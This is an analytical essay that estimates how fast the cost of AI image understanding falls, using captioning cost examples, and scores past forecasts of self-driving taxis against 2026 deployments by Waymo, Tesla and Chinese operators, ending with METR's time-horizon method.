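The questions she says have replaced the old ones are less about reading a picture correctly. They include how to make models work across cultures with different expectations, and how to train them on far fewer examples, since universities can't afford to train on billions. She is also puzzled that image generators can draw detailed scenes while their internal representations do badly at simple classification.

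A language model can list the steps for making an omelette, but a robot making one also has to hold the egg properly and press with the right force. Agrawal says vision-language models have not yet proved useful for that.

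## How fast image understanding gets cheaper

Almost every measurement of falling AI prices comes from text. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, but it measured this on mathematics, science and games. Forecasting the cost of captioning a photograph in 2028 requires deciding how much of that decline applies to images.

### The price of a fixed score

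Tracking the price of a fixed level of quality is more informative than comparing list prices alone, because a new model often costs about as much per token as the one it replaces but does more. The researcher chooses a benchmark and a score, such as 75%, and finds the cheapest model that reached it at each date. The price is the number of tokens the model used on the test multiplied by its price per token. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these prices, ln P = a − bt, where P is the price and t is the time in years. The price falls by a factor of e^b each year.

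Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that when Epoch AI applied this method to five benchmarks, the price of a fixed score fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about a thirteenth of what it was (0.53⁴). The price fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. (Roodman and Bye call the model o3, but Epoch AI's own table lists their release date, 31 January, for the smaller o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye give the fall as 725-fold, while these rounded prices imply 750-fold. At the average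 rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold (13^1.5) over 18 months.

The age of the score explains part of the difference, because 75% was fairly new in January 2025. Roodman and Bye report that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium. If the quarterly rate slows steadily between those two values, the price of a new score falls about 140-fold in its first 18 months, which leaves a factor of five unexplained.

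A fixed cut-off can also turn a small improvement into a large drop in the measured price. Suppose the cut-off is 75%, the cheapest model that reaches it costs 30 cents a question, and another model scores 74% for one cent. If the second model's next version scores 76% at the same price, the measured price falls 30-fold, although the model has improved by only two percentage points.

Something like this may have happened on FrontierMath, where costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). Averaging over many scores and benchmarks smooths out such jumps, but an example chosen because it is striking often contains one.

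Other studies also found that prices fell at different rates for different scores. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest score band and only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Epoch AI had earlier estimated falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, but warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

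### Much lower estimates

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a hedonic index for text and code models. It relates the list prices of the models on sale to their estimated capability, then calculates how the price of a given capability changed each month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

A 40% fall is a factor of only 1.7. The gap is large partly because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index also includes expensive models. But Zhu found a fairly slow decline even among the cheapest models. The lowest price per token for a model above the median capability of January 2025 fell by 37% a year. For a model in the top quarter, it fell by 57%, which fits Epoch AI's finding that more advanced performance gets cheaper faster. Zhu's index also measures price per token,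 so it leaves out changes in how many tokens a model needs to answer a question.

Two other estimates lie in between. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that its quality-adjusted price index for text models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 50% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates the fall at about 70% a year.

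Most of the price decline comes from new models. Zhu found that models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper a year, and that half of the decline in the index happened in two months when new models arrived. The index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. A company that still uses the model it chose two years ago has therefore missed most of the savings. To get them, it has to switch models and test the new one on its own pictures.

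### How a picture becomes a bill

None of these estimates covers image understanding. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) used tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The OECD's *AIKoD data* describes a price database with categories for text, image generation and two kinds of audio model, but none for models that take a picture and answer in text.

Text prices should partly carry over to images, because the language model is by far the largest part of a vision-language model. But the price of a picture also depends on how many tokens it becomes, which varies by developer. Qwen3-VL uses one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens, and a 2,048 by 2,048 pixel picture takes 4,096.

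For GPT-4o, OpenAI shrank large pictures until the shorter side was 768 pixels, then charged 85 tokens plus 170 for each 512-pixel tile needed to cover the result. The 1,024-pixel square needed four tiles, or 765 tokens. A 4K screenshot took 1,105 tokens, compared with 8,160 under Qwen3-VL's rule at full size. But GPT-4o received only an eighth of the screenshot's pixels, so the saving doesn't help someone who needs the model to find a tiny button.

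The rule for converting images into tokens can cancel out a price cut. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini in July 2024, input cost 15 cents per million tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4o, so text was 33 times cheaper. But OpenAI counted a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture as 25,501 tokens for the smaller model, 33 times as many as for GPT-4o, so the picture cost about 0.38 cents to process with either model.

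### Captioning a million photographs

Suppose a picture library wants 100-token captions for a million photographs, each 1,024 pixels square, and sends a 35-token instruction with each photograph. At the start of 2025, GPT-4o, one of the leading vision-language models, cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The library would have paid $2,000 for 800 million input tokens and $1,000 for 100 million output tokens, or $3,000 in total.

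By late 2026 it could use the open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and scores about as well as GPT-4o on MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions with images. Each photograph would take 1,024 tokens instead of 765. Prices vary between hosting companies, but at an illustrative 10 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens, the input would cost $106 and the output $40. The total of $146 is about a twentieth of the earlier price.

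Equal MMMU scores don't guarantee equally good captions, because the scores depend so much on language skill. The library should compare the two models on a few hundred of its own photographs before switching.

The table shows what the $3,000 job from January 2025 would cost 23 months later if image prices had fallen at each of the rates estimated for text.

| Source of the rate | Fall per year | Cost in December 2026 |
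|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | $1,130 |
| OECD | 2-fold | $760 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.3-fold | $300 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | $137 to $36 |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | $22 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 50. The $146 in the example is close to the result from the slower of Gundlach and colleagues' two rates, but it can't confirm that rate because the hosting price is only an illustration. The last two rows are more relevant to a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, since they measure what that buyer would pay.

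### How long free models take to catch up

Commoditisation also depends on how long open-weight models take to match the leading paid ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay on an index of general capability. The delay at an open model's release is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, and by then the delay had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

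These figures are consistent with the average delay of four months that Epoch AI reports for 2026. However, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a delay of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, so the longer delay may be closer to what users notice in their own work.

The delay is also hard to extrapolate. Dborin's *Prediction* used a plot of the gap between open and closed models to forecast that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was three months behind. Stanford HAI reports that the gap briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

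For pictures, MMMU provides a rough comparison. GPT-4o scored 69% when OpenAI released it in May 2024. Three of Alibaba's open-weight models later scored about 70%, according to the company's own figures:

| Model | Parameters | Released | Months after GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 billion | January 2025 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 32 billion | March 2025 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | October 2025 | 17 |

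The 32-billion-parameter model can run on one high-end gaming card if the user stores its parameters at lower precision. Its ten-month delay is within the range Epoch AI found for such cards on text tests. The 8-billion-parameter model, which suits a good laptop, took seven months longer. These delays come from one public benchmark and one developer, so they could be quite different for another visual skill. For example, the best small open models were still about 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra at pointing to small controls in professional software.

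A narrow skill can reach a phone much sooner than general image understanding. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. This task only requires recognising diseases of one plant, which is much easier than answering any question about any photograph.

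Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will win a growing share of the market for repetitive automated tasks. Captioning a picture library is one such task. In an earlier article, Interconnects argued that costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models move on to more valuable ones. The forecast gives no figure for the share, so it will be hard to score unless the change is large.

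### Two more years at the same rate

If the price falls 13-fold a year, it falls 169-fold (13 × 13) in two years, and the $146 captioning job would then cost 86 cents. At Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate of 5-fold a year, it would cost $5.84.

The slower figure is more plausible for this job, because models first reached GPT-4o's MMMU score in 2024. If the price of that score kept falling 4.7-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found after two years, the total fall would be 22-fold and the job would cost $6.60. The price of a visual skill that models have only just learned might fall much faster, by about 350-fold in its first two years, assuming the same steady slowdown as before. The 13-fold average would therefore overestimate the savings on the older skill and underestimate them on the newer one.

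These calculations assume that the task stays the same, but people often use cheaper models to do more. If the captioning model wrote 2,000 tokens per photograph instead of 100, counting both reasoning and caption, the output would cost $800 instead of $40. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The OECD warns that the cost of using AI may rise even as the price per token falls, because agents use many more tokens per task.

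Doubling the width and height of the pictures also raises the input cost of the captioning job, from $106 to $413. This extra cost may be unavoidable if the model has to read small print.

Video needs far more tokens. At one frame a second and 1,024 tokens a frame, an hour of video takes 3.7 million tokens and costs 37 cents at the illustrative price. That is cheap for one recording, but a shopping centre would pay about $885 a day for 100 cameras running continuously. It could cut the bill by shrinking the frames or analysing only one every ten seconds, but at that interval the system might miss a theft that takes three seconds.

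Prices may also be too low to last. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors pay for part of the apparent progress. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that two heavily used models became more expensive after customers adopted them: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026.

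Subsidies are less likely to distort the prices of open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so competition keeps their price close to the cost of running them, and hosts have little reason to lose money for long. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell only slightly more slowly for open-weight models than for closed ones. After accounting for cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall in price to better methods. Subsidies therefore can't explain most of the decline, although ending them could still raise the price of a particular service.

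Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a larger model. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of equally dependable work. It also expects that models below a certain size can't have strong general abilities, however they are trained. In captioning, the first sign of this limit might be a small model that describes ordinary holiday photographs well but invents details in an X-ray or a street scene at night.

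### When a person checks every answer

Suppose the picture library employs someone to check every caption. At ten seconds each, a million captions take 2,778 hours to check, which costs about $55,600 at $20 an hour. The 20-fold drop in the model's price therefore cuts the library's total cost by only 5%, from about $58,600 with GPT-4o to $55,700 with the cheaper model.

Using AI still saves a lot of money. If a person needs a minute to write a caption from scratch, a million captions cost about $333,000 in labor. Even at 2025 prices, nearly all of the saving came with the first model good enough that people only had to check its captions.

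Mira, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, made a similar point about AI work in general. The full cost of a finished task includes failed attempts, software to verify the result and a person to approve it, and Mira expects it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. There is little evidence so far. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen, but had token counts from only one point in time.

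More complicated work still needs checking, even with better models. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Captioning is much simpler, so a library might reasonably check captions less.

The company could, for example, check a random sample of 1,000 captions for about $56. If 20 were wrong, it would estimate an error rate of 2%, give or take about one percentage point. That may be good enough for a searchable archive. But around 20,000 captions in the full collection would be wrong, and the sample would not show which ones. If the pictures were food labels and the captions listed allergens, the company would still have to check them all.

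A second model can narrow the search for mistakes. If two models caption every photograph and disagree on 4% of them, a person has to check only those 40,000, which takes 111 hours and costs about $2,200. This method misses any mistake that both models make, and models trained on similar pictures may well share mistakes. For example, both might read a stopped clock as 10:10.

The library would therefore gain more from a model that reliably flags doubtful captions than from another price cut. If it checks every caption, halving the time per check would save about $28,000, while a free model would save $146.

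## Self-driving cars: dated forecasts and what happened

The picture library gained little from cheaper models because a person still had to check every caption. A taxi company has the same problem if an employee has to sit in a self-driving car and watch, because the company still pays wages for every vehicle. Carmakers and technology firms have given many dates for when nobody would need to watch, and most of those dates have passed.

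Engineers describe driving automation in levels. At level 2, the car steers and brakes but a person has to supervise it. At level 4, the car drives without needing a person ready to take over, but may be limited to certain areas or weather. Level 5 has no such limits. In January 2026 no company claimed to have reached level 5, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), an annual review by the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

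### Promises with deadlines

Forecasts of driverless cars are much older than the technology. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised them by 1960, and it promised them again at the 1964 fair. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* takes both examples from a book by Peter Norton (Brooks, 2022).

In 2017 Brooks copied 23 predictions by industry leaders from a website that collected them. Seventeen were due by the end of 2021, and he judged that none had come true. His January 2026 version of the list has 20 predictions, 18 of them due, and he again counts no successes.

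Ford set a typical target in its press release of 16 August 2016, headlined "Ford Targets Fully Autonomous Vehicle for Ride Sharing in 2021". *Demand Estimation and Chance-Constrained Fleet Management for Ride Hailing* (2017) cites the release.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has repeatedly set deadlines about a year away. Brooks records several. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026) cites a July 2025 Fortune headline that contains another, and a later headline about the delay.

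| Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Audi: full autonomy by 2017 | Missed |
| August 2016 | Ford: a fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021 | Ford launched no driverless taxi service |
| April 2019 | Musk: a million self-driving Tesla taxis by the end of 2020 | None by then, and none a year later |
| July 2025 | Musk: cars that Tesla doesn't own start joining its taxi network in 2026 | In October 2026 Tesla put off unsupervised driving to the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its taxi zones |
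| 2025 | Musk: taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025 | Miami, Dallas and Houston had rides without safety staff by November 2026 |
| October 2025 | Musk: 500 taxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | In November he said Tesla would double the fleet, which had started at 30 |

The six-city forecast was the nearest to success, since half of it came true within eleven months of the deadline.

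Brooks published his own list of forecasts on 1 January 2018 to counter what he saw as hype. For most items, he expected the event "no earlier than" a given year. He promised to review the list every January until 2050.

| Item, shortened | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Arguably early: Waymo had a service in Chandler, Arizona, by 2020 |
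| Such taxis in 10 major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo serves 14 cities, but with cars used only as taxis |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop anywhere the passenger likes | 2032 | Arguably early: Waymo in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet due |
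| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, and by 2031 at the latest | Not yet due |

Brooks also made predictions about special motorway lanes for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves. No such lanes had appeared by the dates he gave. But by 2022 he had noticed that nobody was working on either idea, and he wondered whether he deserved any credit for predicting that they would not arrive soon.

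### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States. On 1 September 2026 it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Access was gradual at first, but on 14 October Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a ride (*From the road*, 2026). Later that month it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, including Nashville and Los Angeles (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

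California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. The total was 50% higher than in September 2025.

Over the third quarter as a whole, Waymo gave 3% fewer rides than in the second. It had stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed only at the end of July, which probably explains much of the dip. Its cars still drove 18% more miles, and they carried no passenger on 47.9% of the miles, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas.

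Tesla started much later but has expanded quickly. When it launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat of every car. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor inside by late July 2026, and more than a million by 3 September. On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city with rides without a supervisor in the car, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026).

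Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was responding to a chart that put Tesla at 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one October week and Waymo at 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo's figure was its weekly average for April to June. Nationwide, Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in that period, seven times Tesla's best week.

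On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving. A tracking site that combines public data with users' reports put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles. The fleet includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas.

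Amazon's Zoox also uses vehicles without a steering wheel. In January 2026 it gave free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people whose applications it had approved.

The main Chinese operators are Pony AI, WeRide and Baidu's Apollo Go. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). In September it began a fully driverless trial for invited passengers in Zagreb. Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) puts WeRide's fleet at more than 1,800 at the end of July. Baidu reported about 34 million autonomous kilometres for Apollo Go in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

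| Operator | Fleet | Distance per week | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 2,500 at the end of 2025 | 3.90 million miles (April to June) | 14 US cities |
| Tesla | more than 1,300 (December) | 558,000 miles (best week to mid-October) | 7 US cities without safety staff |
| Apollo Go | – | about 1.6 million miles (July to September) | 30 cities |
| Pony AI | 2,768 (September) | – | China, with trials abroad |
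| WeRide | more than 1,800 (July) | – | more than 60 cities in 13 countries |

The distances are not strictly comparable, because Apollo Go's total may include journeys with a safety operator on board. Large fleets aren't necessarily profitable. Pony AI had revenue of $44.6 million and an operating loss of $68.7 million in the quarter. Huxiu reports that Pony AI's newest cars cover their own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but not the company's spending on research, its head office and expansion into new cities.

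### Does a car that can ask for help drive itself?

Brooks argues that none of these American services is driverless in the sense people meant in 2018. He says a self-driving car then meant one with no human involved in its operation, whether in the car, in a vehicle following it or at a company office. Waymo, Zoox and the defunct General Motors subsidiary Cruise all had staff whom a car could contact when it got stuck. Cruise admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time.

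Brooks describes meeting an empty Waymo on the steep street where he lives in San Francisco. A delivery truck was unloading a pallet that stuck out past the truck's side, and the Waymo tried to squeeze through. Brooks walked towards it until it backed away, but it tried twice more. It then turned partway round, paused and drove off uphill. He inferred that a remote worker had told it where to go. He thinks a human driver would have realised that the truck would eventually leave uphill, and would have turned round.

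His second reason is economic. Driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because companies would not have to pay drivers, but paying remote workers reduces that saving. So does paying people to clean the cars, plug them in, or close a door that a passenger left open, which earns them about $20.

The third reason is that many cars can need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived together that replies were slow, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

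Other writers call a car "driverless" if nobody inside can take over. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) calls Waymo's 2020 service "fully driverless" in the same passage that describes how heavily it relied on remote assistance. The argument for this usage is that the remote worker gives advice while the car steers and brakes. Brooks himself agrees that this differs from a driver taking the wheel.

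How often the cars need help matters for the economic argument. Brooks wrote that they were believed to need it every few miles. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles and about four per 100 rides. This count may leave out questions that a worker answers while the car keeps moving, so the cars could need help more often than it shows.

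If each stop takes two minutes of a worker's time and the cars average 15 miles an hour, one worker could handle the stops of roughly 400 cars. Even if the workload were ten times as high, Waymo would need only one remote worker for every 40 cars on the road, instead of 40 drivers. That saves wages, but the savings have to cover the cost of expensive vehicles and a lot of driving without passengers.

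That calculation uses an average, which can mislead when many requests arrive at once, as they could in the power cut. The Californian figure is 73 stops an hour across the state. If half of the 7,000 dark signals had led to a request over ten hours, San Francisco alone would have generated 350 an hour. After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars more information about outages so that they could proceed with fewer checks. An earthquake might lead to different requests and also cut the mobile network that carries them.

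Brooks is therefore right that the software still can't handle everything by itself. His economic objection is weaker, because Waymo now runs a large service with far fewer people than a conventional taxi company would need to drive the same cars.

### Scoring both camps

A scorer has to apply the same definition of self-driving to the industry's forecasts and to Brooks's. If remote help disqualifies a car, all the industry forecasts that were due have failed, and none of the milestones Brooks forecast has arrived before his date. If remote help is allowed, Waymo's Chandler service counts, and it was running by 2020, around the time many optimists had predicted. Brooks's date of 2032 for a San Francisco-style service then looks eight years too late.

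He partly concedes this. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years ahead of his date. He still objected that Waymo uses remote workers, and that it chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. The second objection is fairly strong, because his prediction required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points.

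Under the looser definition, which counts any company offering driverless rides around much of a major city, Brooks was further off than Ford. Ford's forecast of 2021 was about three years too early. Brooks predicted "no earlier than" 2032, which was at least eight years too late.

The carmakers did much worse in other respects. They were forecasting what their own companies would do, and most of those companies never launched a service. Many people also expected to own a self-driving car, which is still not possible. Six years after Musk's deadline for a million robotaxis, Tesla had about 1,300. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved in 2025 again includes a target of a million robotaxis.

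The companies behind the seventeen missed predictions shared an assumption that the remaining technical problems were small, so the misses are not independent. A website that collects predictions is also likely to include more bold ones than cautious ones. The record is good evidence that the industry was overconfident in 2016 and 2017, but we can't use it to estimate how often the industry's forecasts fail in general.

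Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts were harder to get wrong than the other forecasters' predictions, because they could fail only if something happened too soon. Someone who forecast "no earlier than 2100" for every invention would have a perfect record today but would have told investors and city planners nothing useful. Brooks's forecast of a ban on human drivers is a fairer test, because he said it would happen between 2027 and 2031 and would be wrong if it came earlier or later.

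In January 2026, though, he judged that his predictions as a whole had been slightly too optimistic. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and he now thinks that was far too optimistic.

Some of Brooks's more recent views are now out of date. In March 2025 he predicted that Waymo and Zoox would decide whether self-driving cars succeeded in the United States and that "no one else matters". In January 2026 he added that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and was years away from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel. By December, Tesla's Cybercabs were carrying passengers in two cities. Tesla was still far behind Waymo in miles, but Brooks had clearly underestimated how soon Tesla would run cars without staff in them.

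He was also slightly too cautious about Waymo. He expected it to have ten cities by the end of 2026 if it kept its promises, and doubted it could then grow fivefold in a year to reach 50. Starting from 14 cities, it would need to grow about 3.6-fold during 2027. That is still a lot for one year, so his 2028 date seems likely to hold even under the looser definition.

### Forecasts one to five years ahead

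Understanding AI's predictions for 2026, which came out in December 2025, are much easier to score because they carry probabilities. Three concern self-driving cars:

- 55%: a Chinese company will have a larger robotaxi fleet than Waymo worldwide.
- 75%: a company will sell the first fully autonomous vehicle to consumers, and it won't be Tesla.
- 70%: Tesla will offer a truly driverless taxi service to the general public in at least one city.

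The Tesla taxi forecast has come true, with a Brier score of 0.09. Its author, Timothy B. Lee, expected truly driverless Teslas because videos had shown empty ones on public roads. He also expected them to spread slowly, as Waymo's had. Tesla was in seven cities by November, whereas Waymo took three years to reach its second. His prediction of slow spread was more accurate if measured by miles driven rather than cities.

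The fleet forecast is hard to settle because Waymo does not reveal its exact fleet size, as Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Pony AI now has more cars than Waymo had a year ago, but Waymo has grown too. Waymo's 3.90 million miles a week would take about 3,700 cars if each drove 150 miles a day, or about 2,800 if each drove 200. Pony AI's target of 3,500 falls between these estimates. Daniel Abreu Marques gave the forecast a 55% chance, close to even odds, and will score 0.20 or 0.30.

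Sophia Tung's forecast about consumer sales depends on what counts as an autonomous car. She defined one as a car that can operate with nobody behind the wheel, at least in some areas, and thought a small company called Tensor might be the first to sell one. By November 2026, Tesla had opened sales of the Cybercab to selected customers. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reports that buyers might receive the car by the end of the year but would not be able to use it.

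The Cybercab already drives as a taxi with nobody behind the wheel, so a scorer could say that Tesla has sold an autonomous car, though one who goes by what the owner can do with it would say that Tesla has not. The forecast scores 0.56 if Tesla counts as first and 0.06 if Tensor or another company does. Depending on how the two open questions are settled, the average for all three forecasts will be between 0.12 and 0.32, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

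LEAP, the standing panel of AI experts, asked more broadly what percentage of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles will provide, according to Reynolds's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the experts forecast 20% for 2030.

It is too early to score this forecast. If Americans take 70 million ride-hailing trips a week and Waymo reaches its goal of a million a week by the end of 2026, its share would be 1.4%. To reach 20% of those trips four years later, driverless trips would have to grow 14-fold, or almost double every year. If they grew by 50% a year, as Waymo's rides in California did in the year to September, the share would be about 7%.

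California may be a poor guide, because Waymo has been there for years and much of the growth elsewhere comes from new cities. Tesla's trips would also count. But the experts' figure depends on several years of rapid expansion, and a shortage of cars, permits or passengers could limit that expansion even if the software worked perfectly.

### How the wording decides who was right

The same events support quite different verdicts, depending on what a forecaster promised:

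| Wording | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A company offers rides with nobody in the driver's seat | By 2020 |
| Rides across much of a major US city | By the end of 2024 |
| Rides in at least ten US cities | 2026 |
| A car that someone owns can drive without supervision | Not yet |
| Driverless cars provide a fifth of US ride-hailing trips | Not yet |
| The car never needs remote help | Not yet |
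| Any road in any weather | Not yet |

Someone who said in 2016 that driverless cars would arrive by 2020 could claim to have been right based on the first row, but a critic could use the last row to say that the technology still hasn't arrived. Launching a first service depends on whether one company can make the system work in one favourable place. The share of trips depends much more on how many vehicles factories produce, what a ride costs and which cities allow the service.

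Even a narrow forecasting question can have more than one defensible answer. *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate a commercial ride-hailing* (2025), posted on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open in May 2025, covered services that would be open to the public and use autonomous vehicles at the end of that year. Tesla then had employees in the passenger seats in Austin and in the drivers' seats around San Francisco. The answer is two if both areas count, one if the driver's seat must be empty, and zero if no employee can be in the car.

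Tesla's own count was ambiguous in the same way a year later. *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (闫, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tesla claimed its robotaxi service operated in eight cities in Texas, Florida and California. The list of cities without safety staff had seven, none of them in California.

Weather is the hardest condition to judge from a list of the cities served. In January 2026 Brooks pointed out that Waymo had made no promise about places with heavy snow. Waymo has since opened in Denver, but it began admitting the public there in September, so the service has not yet gone through a full winter. Waymo could also meet its commitments by keeping the cars parked on the worst days.

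## Why driving improves more slowly: growth rates and rare situations

Models learned to find small buttons and use ordinary programs within about two years, while Waymo took about six years to expand from its first driverless service to 14 cities. Permits, factories and money explain some of that delay. But driving software also seems to improve more slowly than other AI systems. Its remaining failures are so rare that engineers struggle to find them and to check whether a fix has worked.

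### One scale for software, screens and roads

The broadest comparison of growth rates is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR put very different skills on one scale by measuring each task by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon is the human working time of tasks it completes with 50% success, though the model itself may finish much faster.

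To estimate a horizon, METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, c is the score from guessing, and β describes how much harder longer tasks are. If guessing never works and t equals h, p is 50%. At METR's typical β of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

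When METR had results for individual tasks or for several difficulty levels, it chose the h and β that made those results most likely. For some benchmarks it had only an overall score, so it set β to 0.6 and chose the horizon that would produce that score. For example, if a benchmark has equal numbers of one-minute, four-minute and sixteen-minute tasks, a score of 50% implies a horizon of four minutes, and a score of 27% implies one minute.

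METR needed a different method for driving because drives aren't scored. It used reports from Tesla owners on how far their cars went between disengagements, when the driver takes over. It converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. A car that averages 100 miles between takeovers, half on each kind of road, drives for an average of 150 minutes between them. If a takeover is equally likely at every moment, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/150), which falls to 50% at 150 × ln 2, or about 104 minutes.

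| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving system | – | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

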